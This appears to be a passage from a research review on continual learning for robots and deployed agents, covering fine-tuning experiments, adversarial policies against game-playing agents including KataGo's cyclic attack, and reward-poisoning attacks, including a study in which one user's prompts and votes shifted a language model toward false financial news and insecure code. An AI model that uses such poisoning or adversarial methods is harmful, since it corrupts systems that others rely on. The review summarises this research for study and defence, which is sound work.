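After a large change in dynamics, training from scratch can work better than fine-tuning. On the changed tasks, MBPO, which learns a world model and a policy from scratch, averaged 59 after 100,000 steps. Three established fine-tuning methods, AWAC, PEX and Cal-QL, averaged between 40 and 45 across datasets of varying quality. Pretraining was still valuable when the data included expert behavior, with AWAC averaging 72 and Cal-QL 77.

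## Experiments on physical robots

Training from scratch can be sensible in a simulator, but a physical robot usually collects data too slowly for it. Experiments on hardware therefore tend to compare a frozen policy with fine-tuning. They are small, typically with 5 to 50 trials per result and often a single trained policy.

### A grasping arm and five changes

In an early large study from 2020, Julian and colleagues used a seven-joint Kuka arm that picks objects out of a bin using a camera. They pretrained its policy on 580,000 recorded grasps and let it keep learning during another 28,000. The policy then succeeded in 96% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, and in 86% with six difficult objects they used for most of the study.

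Many changes had no effect on the frozen policy's performance, including moving the gripper 5 centimeters sideways, switching on household lamps and changing the color of the work surface. Julian and colleagues needed five more severe changes to cause a clear drop in performance. Two were physical: moving the gripper 10 centimeters sideways, and fitting one that was narrower, stiffer and a centimeter longer. The other three were visual: a checkerboard pattern under the objects, a harsh halogen light, and transparent bottles.

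For each change, the frozen policy made 800 grasp attempts, which took about eight hours. The researchers fine-tuned a separate policy on each of six amounts of this data, from 25 attempts to all 800, and tested every policy on at least 50 grasps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | Kind of change | Frozen | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | From scratch, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
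| Gripper moved 10 cm | Physical | 43 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 91 | 98 | 37 |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | Physical | 75 | 93 | 67 | 80 | 51 | 90 | 69 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | Visual | 50 | 67 | 48 | 71 | 47 | 89 | 90 | 0 |
| Harsh light | Visual | 32 | 23 | 16 | 52 | 44 | 58 | 63 | 4 |
| Transparent bottles | Visual | 49 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 65 | 58 | 66 | 27 |
| Original setup | None | 86 | 98 | 81 | 84 | 78 | 93 | 89 | 0 |

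Fine-tuning on all 800 attempts, less than 0.2% of the amount of data used in pretraining, raised success from 43% to 98% for the moved gripper and from 32% to 63% under harsh light. A network with random starting weights learned little from the same 800 attempts, and one pretrained to classify photographs reached at most 47% success, so pretraining on grasping was essential.

The moved gripper is the closest of the five to a dynamics shift, because the same command now puts the fingers in a different place. It also changes the camera image, and fine-tuning considerably altered the network's image-processing layers. Because the change is visible, the result may not apply to wear that does not show in the image.

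### Noise and the best of six

If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in a test of 50 grasps will typically be off by about seven percentage points. Julian and colleagues, for example, twice tested the frozen policy with the moved gripper and measured 47% and 43%. They also summarize each condition by the best of its six fine-tuned policies, which favors lucky results.

The last row of the table shows how large this effect can be. Nothing had changed in that setup, and the six policies averaged 87%, close to the frozen policy's 86%. The best of them scored 98%, an apparent gain of 12 points. Chance variation in the tests alone would be expected to inflate the best of six scores by about six points.

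The gain for the longer gripper is the most doubtful. Its best policy scored 93%, against 75% for the frozen one, but had trained on only 25 attempts. The six policies averaged exactly 75%, and the one trained on the most data scored 69%. The gains for the moved gripper, the checkerboard and the harsh light are much more certain. In all three cases, training on either 400 or 800 attempts led to large improvements, and the 55-point gain for the moved gripper is more than seven times the typical error of such a comparison.

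Small datasets also gave erratic results. In four of the five changed conditions, the policy trained on 200 attempts did worse than the one trained on 100. Some of these gaps, such as the drop from 80% to 51% with the longer gripper, are too large to be test noise, so the policies must have differed in quality. An operator who fine-tunes on an hour or two of data could get a good policy or one worse than the original, and would have to test it to find out.

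### Successive rounds, and one that ran too long

Operators may have to fine-tune the same policy many times. Julian and colleagues tested this with five successive rounds, each starting from the previous round's weights and adding 800 attempts. Success was 63% after the round for harsh light, 74% after bottles, 86% after the checkerboard, 88% after the longer gripper and 91% after the moved gripper. The best policies fine-tuned directly from the original reached 63%, 66%, 90%, 93% and 98% for the same five changes, respectively.

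The chain fell behind by four, five and seven points in its last three rounds. A slow loss of plasticity would produce this pattern, but five rounds are too few to tell, each gap is within the noise, and the comparison again uses the best of six. With the same 800 attempts, the chain did much better on the longer gripper than direct fine-tuning, 88% against 69%.

The researchers found no forgetting of the original task in simulated or physical experiments, although the curves they published for this result come from the simulator. Mixing old grasps into each training batch probably helped prevent forgetting.

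Training for too long did far more harm than training repeatedly. In one run using 400 grasp attempts with the moved gripper, the success rate rose until about 500,000 weight updates, then collapsed below that of the frozen policy and never recovered. The network had overfitted to a few hundred examples. Each success rate was measured over as few as ten grasps, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the collapse is too large to be noise.

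Nothing in the training data showed when to stop. Julian and colleagues chose 500,000 updates for the whole study based on this run and several others, which may partly explain why the moved gripper had the best results. They suggest alternating between training on stored data and testing on the robot.

They still preferred this approach to updating the policy after every few grasps. A policy that learns online must stay good enough to collect useful data throughout, so even a temporary setback can slow learning. They showed this in a simulator with a policy whose success rate had dropped to about 15%. It recovered fully within 5,000 grasps when they kept all its weights, but had barely reached 30% by then when they replaced its final layers with new ones. The physical arm made 100 grasps an hour, so 5,000 grasps would take it 50 hours. Resetting the last layers, one of the proposed cures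 for lost plasticity, could therefore add many hours of training on a real robot.

### Half an hour of data for a two-legged robot

The arm's experiments mix physical and visual changes, but the 2026 study by Dai and colleagues changes only the dynamics. Their method retrains a policy inside an adapted world model. Their robot, the TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and stands on two pointed feet, so small disturbances can topple it. They mounted 15 kilograms on its body in one test and had it walk on an oily surface in the other.

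The original policy was trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2, so both conditions were outside its training range. The researchers saved 320 versions of the policy during pretraining and picked 20 to collect the new data. These 20 ran for a total of about 30 minutes per condition, or about a minute and a half each.

The first experiment compared five methods in a simulator that differed from the training simulator. The robot received a new command for speed and direction every ten seconds, and a segment counted as a success if the robot did not fail during it. The results are averages over three training runs.

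| Method | Success, 15 kg load | Speed error, load (m/s) | Success, slippery floor | Speed error, slippery (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 1.29 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Wide randomization | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| RMA | 70% | 0.44 | 95% | 0.28 |
| System identification | 96% | 0.32 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Adapted in the world model | 97% | 0.24 | 99% | 0.27 |

The zeros for wide randomization come from its crouching gait, which the study counted as a failure in both conditions. An operator who only needs a load carried across a room might accept the crouch. The study does not report speed errors for this gait, so readers cannot tell how well the crouching robot followed its commands.

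System identification failed on the slippery floor because it greatly overestimated the friction. The resulting policy did even worse than the one with narrow randomization, probably because the narrow one had at least trained on floors with a coefficient of 0.4. Friction is harder to infer from recorded motion than mass is, because a load affects every step, while the friction limit matters only when a foot is slipping or about to slip.

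The adapted policy was the only one that did very well in both conditions, though its lead in each was small. With the load, its success rate was nearly the same as system identification's, but it followed commands more closely and used about 25% less power. On the slippery floor, RMA came within four points of the adapted policy without any data from the changed robot. RMA averaged 70% with the load, but its training runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 26 points), so some of its policies may have coped much better than others.

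Dai and colleagues also tested how much the variety of the data matters under the original dynamics. With the number of recorded steps fixed at 40,000, data from a single policy gave a normalized return of 0.15, data from 50 policies gave 0.42 and data from all 320 gave 0.90. The adaptation runs succeeded with only 20 policies, perhaps because the world model already captured most of the robot's behavior and needed only a correction.

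On the physical robot, the original policy failed all five trials under each condition. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oily surface. The adapted policy was clearly better, but five trials per condition are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. Four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate between about 28% and 99%.

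The physical trials also left out the strongest competing methods, RMA and system identification, which ran only in the simulator. The hardware results therefore show that fine-tuning beats a policy trained on a narrow range of conditions, but not that it beats a good history-conditioned policy. Kumar and colleagues' four-legged A1 usually crossed an oily plastic sheet with its policy weights frozen. Walking on oil is harder for a robot with two pointed feet, but the A1's result suggests that the two-footed robot may not have needed fine-tuning to do it.

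### Correcting a world model on Teflon and foam

A related method updates the predictions used for control and leaves the policy unchanged. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) pretrained a world model in simulation, which a planner then used to control a physical robot. They collected data in rounds and updated only the part of the model that predicts what follows an action. The parts that interpret observations and score outcomes stayed fixed, much as in JEPA-TTT, so the updates needed no measured rewards.

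They tested the method on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on two surfaces where the dynamics differed from those in its simulated training. One was a gentle slope covered in Teflon, which the robot crossed with slippery plastic around its feet. The other was a pair of thick memory-foam pads. The robot made five attempts with each method at each of three speeds, for 15 attempts per method on each surface.

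| Method | Real data | Teflon slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model and planner, frozen | None | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Imitation policy, frozen | None | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Imitation policy, fine-tuned with IQL | 32–36 minutes | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Imitation policy, fine-tuned with RLPD | 32–36 minutes | 0 of 15 | No result |
| World model and planner, updated | 32–36 minutes | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

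The two conventional fine-tuning methods made the robot perform worse on the slope. At the lowest speed, the robot covered an average of 1.49 meters of the 1.82-meter course with the frozen imitation policy. After fine-tuning with RLPD, an off-policy algorithm, it covered 0.32 meters, and after IQL it did not advance. On the foam, RLPD made the robot so unstable that the researchers could not evaluate it.

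These failures resemble the early performance drops seen in simulated fine-tuning, which can last for hundreds of thousands of steps. At 50 steps a second, 36 minutes is about 107,000 steps, so both methods might have recovered with more time. To test this, the operators would have had to keep a stumbling robot running for hours.

The updated world model avoided this because learning to predict the next state is simpler than learning the value of actions. The model had predicted that a foot on Teflon would hold, but after the update it correctly predicted a slip, and the planner chose steps that allowed for one. When Levy and colleagues also let the observation part of the model change, performance collapsed because the fixed scoring parts could no longer interpret their input.

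Two assembly tasks on a robot arm, inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg, gave similar results with 15 to 30 minutes of data. Over 20 trials, the method typically scored about twice as high as any competing method, and successes per minute rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

More accurate predictions stop helping once the fixed scoring can no longer distinguish good outcomes from slightly better ones, and the researchers expect that near-perfect success may require updating the scoring as well. The planner also has to evaluate hundreds of action sequences 50 times a second, which required a laptop with a powerful graphics processor. The two-legged robot's adapted policy does not need this search during use.

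Freezing perception may suit changes that leave the robot's view intact. On Teflon, the Go2 sensed the ground and its joints as usual, and only its footing was different. Freezing may be less suitable for changes like the moved gripper, where fine-tuning altered the arm's image-processing layers even though the change was physical.

### A humanoid that stops to learn

Falls are a greater danger for a humanoid, so in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) confined the random exploration needed for learning to a world model. With their method, LIFT, the robot itself always takes the best action according to its policy. The world model combines known equations of motion with a network that estimates contact forces and friction.

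Most of the LIFT fine-tuning experiments moved a policy from one simulator to another. In these experiments, policies fine-tuned with LIFT learned to walk at new speeds within 40,000 steps, or about 13 minutes of robot time, while fine-tuning with PPO, SAC and a third algorithm eventually collapsed.

The physical test used a Booster T1 humanoid. After 80 to 590 seconds of data, the robot stood straighter, stepped more smoothly and kept a steadier speed, and average scores improved across three runs. But the researchers had removed most of the penalties on energy use from the starting policy's training so that it would fail on the real robot. An ordinary policy from the same pretraining process walked on grass, mud and slopes without any fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a few minutes of data can repair a bad policy, but not that a well-trained one would have needed fine-tuning.

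Those few minutes of data took several hours to collect and use. The robot walked for at most eight seconds at a time, then waited while the computer updated the world model and the policy, so 590 seconds of walking required at least 74 rounds. Even if the whole process took only two hours, the robot was moving for about 8% of the time.

### Robots that learn while they work

None of these robots did its normal job while learning. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to continual online learning. It used 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy while restocking grocery shelves, brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making juice and packing shoes. The robots sent their experience to a central computer, which kept training and sent new weights to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. Unlike the humanoid, they did not have to stop and wait.

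The run lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. Afterwards the policy's average score was 0.95 over eight tasks. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a fixed policy that had only imitated human demonstrations. These scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not pure success rates.

About half of the improvement on the long tasks came before the robots started learning online. Reinforcement learning on stored data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.79, and four hours of online learning raised it by another 0.12. A rival method that trained only on successful attempts reached 0.73 after the same four hours. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to learning from failures as well as successes.

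The experiment is weak evidence about dynamics shifts. Objects, shelves and instructions varied, but no one changed how the robots responded to their commands. The run also had a planned end, so by a strict definition it was fine-tuning during deployment. Four hours is too short to show whether the policy would keep its plasticity over months.

Sixteen robots collect as much data in an hour as one robot would in two working days. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses shared updates during deployment for up to 96 robots, without additional expert demonstrations of the right actions. Its experiments hold the time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also collect more data. Pooling data from a fleet helps only with changes that the robots share. If one robot has a worn joint, the other 95 provide little information about it, and a shared update could even worsen that robot's performance.

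### What learning on hardware costs

The published minutes of data are only part of the bill, as a comparison of the studies shows.

| Study | New data | Failures while learning | Other time and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | 15 minutes to 8 hours per change | Missed grasps | 14 days of robot time for the whole study |
| Dai and colleagues | About 30 minutes per change | No count of falls | 20 policies to deploy in turn |
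| Levy and colleagues (walking) | 32 to 36 minutes per surface | One rival method destabilized the robot; no count of falls | A laptop for planning |
| Huang and colleagues | 80 to 590 seconds | People stopped unsafe attempts; no count of falls | Several hours, motion capture, resets, battery changes |
| Wang and colleagues | About 60 robot-hours in 4 hours | Failed tasks became training data | People stepped in to correct robots and scored the tests |

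Testing can take longer than collecting the training data. The grasping study used more than 15,000 attempts over about a month, but only 4,800 of them went into its six datasets. An operator who adapts one policy would need far fewer tests than a study of 54 policies. Still, if 100 training grasps take an hour, testing the old and new policies with 50 grasps each takes another hour.

How much a failure matters depends mostly on the robot. When the arm misses an object, it loses under a minute and can try again. Its frozen policy also collected all the data for fine-tuning, so an arm that has to keep working anyway loses nothing extra during data collection. With the moved gripper, it would make about 43 successful grasps an hour while collecting data and 98 after fine-tuning. A legged robot whose frozen policy always fails must instead collect its data while stumbling, and the three walking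 studies do not report how many falls that involved. Without those counts, readers cannot compare the methods by number of falls, which matters most when the robot is expensive.

Resets also take effort that is easy to overlook. To restart the humanoid after each interruption, Huang and colleagues switched its joints to a damped mode that limited further motion, guided it back to the starting area with its factory walking controller, and used another controller to stand it in the same position. People watched throughout and stopped the robot whenever it drifted toward an obstacle. The arm needed much less attention, and it mixed up the objects in its bin between test grasps by making random sweeping movements.

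Learning on a physical robot also requires a way to measure what the algorithm uses. The humanoid could not sense its own height, so it had to stay within view of a laboratory's motion-capture cameras. Its speed estimates also drifted because they came from adding up accelerations. The two methods that kept a fixed or calculated reward inside a world model required the least, only recorded motion. For tasks such as making tea, a robot needs a judgment of whether it succeeded. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes earlier work by Ghasemipour and colleagues that automates this judgment by predicting how many steps remain until the task is done, which lets a fleet practice with limited supervision.

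## Tests with attackers who cause the change

An opponent can look for a policy's weak points and exploit them, whereas worn joints and oily floors change a robot's dynamics regardless of where the policy is weak.

When two agents share an environment, each one's behavior is part of the dynamics that the other faces. If T gives the next state after the agent takes action a and its opponent takes action b, then the agent's dynamics are

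P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

P changes whenever the opponent's policy π_opp does, even if the physics in T stays the same. Suppose a goalkeeper who dived left on half of all penalty kicks starts to dive left on 90%. For the kicker, 40% of the probability moves to different next states, a total variation distance of 0.4, although the ball and the pitch are the same.

In the simulation lemma's worst case, the shift sends the agent to the worst possible states at every step. Ordinary wear rarely does that, but an opponent has a reason to try. An opponent can also steer the agent into situations that were rare in training, so good performance in most states offers less protection.

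### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked frozen policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker could play against the victim without limit and see its actions, but could not see its weights or tamper with its observations. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

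In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, and an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so odd behavior alone was not enough to win. A test with random disturbances would have missed this weakness.

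Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary's movements from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting position. The runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse against a normal blocker. Its legs worked as before, so its earlier falls came from how its network responded to the positions of the adversary's body.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that lies down loses. An adversary that knelt in the center beat one victim in most games, but against two others it did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack also did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs, perhaps because the adversary then controlled fewer of the numbers the victim observed.

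#### Fine-tuning against the adversary

Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training against a mix of both opponents reduced the forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against this runner, up from 48% against the original runner.

Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against both fine-tuned runners, and these adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying in the way and tripping the runner, so fine-tuning may have fixed the original weakness but left another. Gleave and colleagues suggested that more rounds of fine-tuning might protect against a wider range of adversaries.

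### Strong Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their games, and more skilled players might not have had the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which stayed fixed.

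The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

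This "cyclic" adversary loses to human amateurs, so it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo without being good at Go. More search helped KataGo only partly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online.

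#### New attacks on updated programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary won again with a slightly different ring.

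Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to attack later versions and tried two defenses of their own. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the victim examines per move. About 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Victim | Defense | Attack | Adversary's wins | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | Cyclic | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
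| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | Cyclic, retrained | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | New type | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from both latest attacks added | Cyclic, retrained | 56% | 65,536 |
| Experimental KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, ninth round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Experimental KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, separately trained | 81% | 512 |
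| New program | Transformer network | Cyclic, retrained | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates are only a rough measure of progress, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the victims searched different numbers of positions. For example, the December 2023 adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. But every updated victim often lost to at least one new adversary.

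The nine-round experiment comes closest to the repeated fine-tuning that Gleave and colleagues proposed. In each round, the victim trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the new victim. With moderate search, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just faced. The victims' success did not carry over to small variations in the ring, although people who know the trick can handle all of them with similar ease.

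The defense did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the victim used moderate search but only 4% when it searched 4,096 positions. The first cyclic adversary had won 97% at that level. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computing, and the hard part is finding the next one before an attacker does.

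Changing the network may help too. *ResTNet* (2024) combines a transformer with a conventional Go network and significantly lowered the cyclic adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70%. The Go results suggest that such a network also needs testing against a newly trained adversary. KataGo switched its practice games to transformer networks in late August 2026. The attacks by Tseng and colleagues predate those networks, but their own transformer lost to attacks, so switching to a transformer does not by itself guarantee safety.

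### How an attacker can steer a learner

An agent that keeps learning can correct a weakness during use, but it does not always recover from an attack. In *When Actions Disappear*, a 2026 study of poker and other games, an adversary removed some of the agents' available moves, and the agents did not recover even with extended training.

Online learning also exposes an agent to poisoning, in which an attacker changes the agent's weights by influencing the rewards or next states it observes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists attacks on rewards, actions and transition dynamics. An attacker may not need access to the training system. According to *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), someone who controls another agent in the environment can steer a learner toward a chosen policy through that agent's behavior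 alone.

#### An experiment with false rewards

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sees each state, action and reward and can change the reward before it reaches the agent. The attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the dynamics. Xu and colleagues measured the attack's size by how many rewards the attacker changed and by the largest single change.

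The experiment covered DQN, PPO, SAC and other algorithms on standard control tasks and simulated robots. Altering the rewards in a small fraction of training steps significantly lowered performance in most cases. Each score came from the best policy in the whole training run, so an operator could not have avoided the damage by picking an earlier version from the same run. Because the attack was present throughout training, the experiment does not show how quickly false rewards would damage an agent that was well trained before the attack began.

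The environment also affects how much an attacker must alter. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes attackers who want the agent to learn a particular policy. The attacker can alter relatively little if false rewards can make every other action look worse without changing the rewards for the desired actions, because the agent tries other actions less often as it settles on the desired policy. In some environments the attacker cannot do this and must keep altering rewards for as long as the agent learns. The proof covers problems with linear rewards and dynamics, but its predictions also helped distinguish easy from difficult targets in deep reinforcement learning.

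#### Feedback from ordinary users

Some systems learn from people their operators do not know. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could lastingly change a language model trained on user feedback, using only prompts and votes on its answers. The changes affected the model's answers to all users and included false financial news and less secure code.

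KataGo also learns from outside data, because volunteers generate its practice games. In one week in 2026, its training site recorded about 408,000 training games from 62 users, with 38% coming from one account. The quality of the data therefore depends on a few contributors, though there is no sign that anyone has abused this arrangement. Contributors are asked on the site to report games that look unusual.

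#### Poisoning without new weights

A policy with fixed weights can be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if its memory includes rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a transformer that learns a new task by reading its recent actions and rewards. False rewards during use can mislead the transformer without changing its weights. RMA's memory contains only states and actions, so false rewards cannot affect it during use. Misleading sensor readings could affect it, but only for the half second they stay in its memory.

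### Defenses and what they cost

Limiting the size of each update reduces the harm from any one false reward. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 50, and the learner moves this estimate 10% of the way toward each new result. A single false result of −1,000 would lower the estimate by 105, or by only 1 if updates were capped at 1 point.

The limit also slows recovery from a genuine shift. If the action's value really falls to 0, the estimate comes within 5 points of the truth after 22 updates without the limit and 47 with it. PPO's clipping of policy changes involves a similar trade-off. Neither limit stops an attacker who makes many small changes in the same direction.

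Checking where feedback comes from does not fully protect an agent either. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which attackers greatly slowed learning even though the system verified the timestamps of its rewards.

Operators can also test each new version on trusted data that outsiders cannot influence, and release it only if it passes. Such tests can take little compute compared with training. KataGo's public run has used about 2.1 million games to rate its networks, compared with 106 million for training. However, these ratings come from games among KataGo networks, which may share a weakness that none of them exploits. The cyclic attack shows that a program can score well on such tests and still lose to a very weak player. Trusted tests therefore need to include attacks, preferably newly trained ones.

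If a test reveals damage, the operators can roll the agent back to an earlier version, but it then loses everything it has learned since that version, including its adjustment to any real change. They also have to remove the false data from the replay buffer, or the agent will learn from it again. They need to know when the attack began, which is difficult because false rewards can resemble the effects of a real change.

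Another defense is to train the agent against poisoning in advance. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained their transformer alongside a population of attackers, and in simple choice problems it outperformed algorithms designed to withstand false rewards. The training required clean environments and the correct action for each situation, which operators of a physical robot may not have.

### Two kinds of exposure

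Freezing a policy prevents attackers from changing its weights, but it gives them a fixed target. An attacker with a copy can search for months for a weakness without the operator noticing, and any successful attack will keep working until the operator changes the system. An attacker may not need a copy of the victim. The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs.

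An attack developed on an old copy of a policy may stop working if the policy keeps learning during use, but attackers can influence the training signal throughout that time. Fine-tuning limits this influence to the data collected for each round, which the operators can inspect before changing any weights. Between rounds, attackers can probe the policy as easily as any other frozen one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it, but they did not test this idea in their experiments.

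### From games to deployed systems

A successful attack in a game proves that a weakness exists, but does not show how likely anyone is to exploit a similar one in a deployed system. The attackers in these experiments could play unlimited games at no risk. A company can limit access and block suspicious accounts, and an attacker who tries to confuse a real vehicle may be injured or caught. Wang and colleagues also note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

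Deployed systems could also be easier to attack than the agents in these games. An opponent in Go can only place stones or pass, and both players know who has won. A service that learns from its users accepts far more varied input, often without a reliable way to judge the result. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical agents, lists many kinds of adversarial training, but most of these defenses were tested in simulators or games. Such tests can compare defenses under the same attack, but they cannot measure how often a real robot would fall or how much damage it would do.

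## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed systems face changes that no experimenter chose, which makes them a good test of continual learning. But they are hard to draw conclusions from, because a company cannot run the same week twice, once with a learning policy and once with a frozen copy. Behdin and colleagues nevertheless build their ICML 2026 position paper around such systems. Their two main examples are Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Both companies reported clear gains, but neither reported comparing its learning policy with a frozen copy.

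### The case for learning throughout deployment

The argument has three premises:

- **Limited capacity.** The world is too complex for the agent to find, or even represent, the best policy with the memory, computing and time it has.
- **Change.** The world keeps changing after deployment.
- **A usable reward.** The agent still receives a reward that its operators can trust.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best agents in such a setting never stop learning, so operators should not freeze theirs. The weak point is that they apply a conclusion about the best possible agents to the agents a company can build. The formal definition of continual reinforcement learning has the same weakness. The paper also answers four objections from people who prefer a fixed policy.

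#### Broad training may be enough

Behdin and colleagues accept that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. Few real tasks are small enough to solve completely, but a policy can be useful without being optimal. Engineers can train it across many conditions, or give it a memory, and accept the remaining loss in performance. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training gives the agent a good start but covers only the dynamics of a finite training phase, which a long deployment will eventually go beyond. This is plausible, but they do not say how long it takes, and the A1 robot carried twice its maximum training load with fixed weights.

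One round of fine-tuning may also be enough to fix a shortfall in performance. *Coordinating Ride-Pooling with Public Transit using Reward-Guided Conservative Q-Learning* (2025) trained a dispatching policy on recorded data, then continued training it online in a simulator. Before the online stage, the policy earned about 89% of the reward it earned afterwards, because the recorded data were incomplete. The result gives no reason to continue training once online training has filled that gap.

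#### Periodic retraining already adapts

Behdin and colleagues list four ways in which the world changes, only some of which are dynamics shifts. The agent's own actions can change it, as when recommendations alter users' tastes, and so can outside causes such as seasons and aging hardware. The operators may adopt new goals, and the agent may meet situations that its training did not include.

Operators can respond to any change in the dynamics by occasionally retraining the agent. Behdin and colleagues object that people usually make the retraining decisions, which limits the agent to what those people know.

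Their practical advice is milder than their thesis. They tell operators to ask whether the system still receives a reward, whether its performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. They limit the claim that a fixed policy gives up performance to systems where all three answers are yes. A company whose weekly retraining works well would answer no to the last question. Periodic retraining may often be enough for slow wear too, as in their Rusting Pendulum, because operators can measure the wear and plan for it.

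#### The reward may be missing or wrong

A home robot may get feedback only occasionally, and a worn sensor can corrupt it. Behdin and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from delayed rewards by comparing its successive value estimates, but they concede that it cannot learn if there is no reward. They restrict their claim to systems with a reliable reward, which excludes many robots and services whose feedback an attacker could poison.

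#### A fixed policy is easier to validate

Before release, engineers can test a fixed policy at length, list its failures and measure its limits. But Behdin and colleagues argue that the world will still change, so a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They also cite research on agents that learn within safety limits or act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

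A fixed policy carries risk, but a learning policy does not necessarily carry less. If conditions stay the same, earlier tests of a fixed policy remain valid, while those of a learning policy may no longer be, because its weights change.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor published its results for Tab in September 2025. The model runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and it has to decide whether to show a suggestion as well as what to suggest. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

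0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The following table applies these changes to 1,000 suggestions from the previous model, using a hypothetical acceptance rate of 25%.

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
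| Acceptance rate | 25% | 32% |
| Accepted | 250 | 253 |
| Rejected | 750 | 537 |

Programmers saw 21% fewer suggestions but accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They got about as much help as before, with fewer interruptions.

A model could plausibly learn this restraint in a single round of training, and a separate filter might also have achieved some of it. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot used such a filter in 2022, a small statistical model with 11 inputs that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. They preferred to train the suggestion model itself, but they report no comparison between the new model and either a filter or a model that had the same reinforcement learning up to some date and was then frozen. To measure the value of continued updates, Cursor would have to assign some users at random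 to that frozen model and see whether the gap between the two models widened.

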